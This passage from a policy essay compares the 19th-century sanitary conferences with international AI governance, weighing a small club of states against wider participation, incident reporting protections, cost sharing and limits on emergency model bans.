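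Caputo and colleagues report that on 5 December Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told AI companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world", but called the safety, security and prosperity of Americans the administration's "North Star". Governments are supposed to protect their own citizens, but no outside body checks how much protection reaches everyone else.

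### The case for a small club

A few governments acting first can keep a secret better than all governments together. If each government that knew how to exploit a flaw had an independent 1% chance of leaking the method before a fix was ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five governments and about 85% with 190. The real probabilities are unknown, but a vulnerable country might well prefer to wait a few weeks rather than have criminals learn the method too.

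Small groups can also act faster. Britain and Austria-Hungary agreed on the outline of the 1892 convention between themselves, and it succeeded where the broader drafts of 1851 had failed. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, similarly proposes that the European Union lead a new organisation because of its regulatory record and its credibility abroad. Waiting for every government to agree could delay action until after an accident.

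Precautions taken where AI is developed can also protect people who had no part in choosing them. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon protects people in Nairobi as well as New York. For this kind of risk, AI companies and their home governments may do more good by making models safe than by giving every country a say in the rules.

The need for secrecy justifies withholding the attack method, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the whole warning. Officials could tell a government which of its systems to replace first without explaining how the attack works. This carries some risk, because naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look. A small international technical team could hold the details and advise governments one at a time, so fewer people would learn them than if officials briefed all 190 governments.

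Segal calls the coordination between AI companies and the US government a positive sign, and it did produce a public warning. But outsiders cannot tell whether it was faster than a wider process would have been, because the companies have not said how long they knew before the NSA spoke on 2 December. The IHR give governments 24 hours to report, and telling one international contact point need not take longer than telling an ally.

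Precautions at the source protect outsiders only if the club includes the important sources and looks for the harms that outsiders face. An American club cannot test an unreleased Chinese model, nor can a Chinese club test an unreleased American one. American officials may also give little attention to a model's failures in Swahili or its effects on an African election.

Clubs of states can be difficult to open to new members later. Egypt lost seats on the Alexandria council in the bargain of 1892 and did not get control of its quarantine until 1938. A club formed for an AI emergency would be easier to defend if its founders set a date for admitting other states.

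### Remedies suggested by the sanitary conferences

Egypt was made to guard Europe against epidemics. An AI agreement could avoid treating states this way by giving them a vote on any duty they would have to carry out. For example, if a rule required data centres in Malaysia to check their customers, Malaysia would help decide what the checks involved and would run them itself.

Governments can also use their votes to protect business even when this reduces safety. A country with many data centres could block a useful check, much as foreign delegates in Constantinople rejected stricter quarantine in 1865. The United States might leave any body in which others could outvote it, as it left the WHO. Governments could reduce both risks by voting only on who does the work and who pays for it, but leading states would still have to accept the result.

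The costs could be divided according to use, as they were under the Ottoman health tax once it rose with a ship's tonnage. A modern equivalent might charge AI companies based on their revenue or the computing power they sell, and give the money to countries that need new equipment or staff. American companies would pay much of this charge, so the United States could refuse it for the same reason that Britain refused the canal tax in 1885. Voluntary payments would be easier to agree on but could stop when a donor's priorities changed.

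Countries and companies that report danger also need protection. The 1903 convention limited quarantine, and an AI agreement could similarly promise that a country would not lose access to chips, models or markets merely because it reported an incident. The European code's rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is a start for companies. The protection should not extend to the conduct being reported, because a negligent company could then escape responsibility by reporting it quickly.

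Reporting rules would also have to cover danger before it causes harm. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require companies to report only after actual harm, much like requiring a port to report plague only after a passenger has died. Even with better rules, governments might punish an honest report, as they did with travel bans after Omicron was reported, and customers could abandon a company that reported a danger, whatever the treaty promised.

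A limit on restrictions would make such a promise more believable. Governments could agree, for instance, that an emergency ban on a model would expire after 14 days unless the government imposing it gave the affected countries its reasons. Under that rule, American officials would have had to justify the last five days of Anthropic's withdrawal in June.

The five-day limit for cholera was based on the disease's incubation period, and AI has no equivalent number. Testing a model for dangerous abilities may take two days or two months. Mistakes can be permanent, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. A general duty to justify restrictions, like the one in the 2005 International Health Regulations, would suit AI better than a fixed number of days, but it would be easier to evade, especially if governments claimed that their evidence was secret.

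Countries that take on burdens could receive something in return, such as early security fixes, help replacing old systems, or access to AI tools that find flaws in their software. Richer regions might want such terms too. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed its plan while Europe still relied on American AI.

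General principles such as equity and solidarity would not be enough to secure these benefits. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) welcomes both principles in the amended health regulations, but, as in the PABS talks, countries would probably want a contract, which could state which fixes they would receive and how soon.

Even a clear contract would be hard to apply to the most valuable tools. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses in a hospital's software can also help attackers find them, so its owner would have security reasons as well as commercial ones to limit access. Sharing fixes is safer than sharing the model. Countries that received only fixes would be better protected, but they would still depend on the leading states to tell them what needed fixing.
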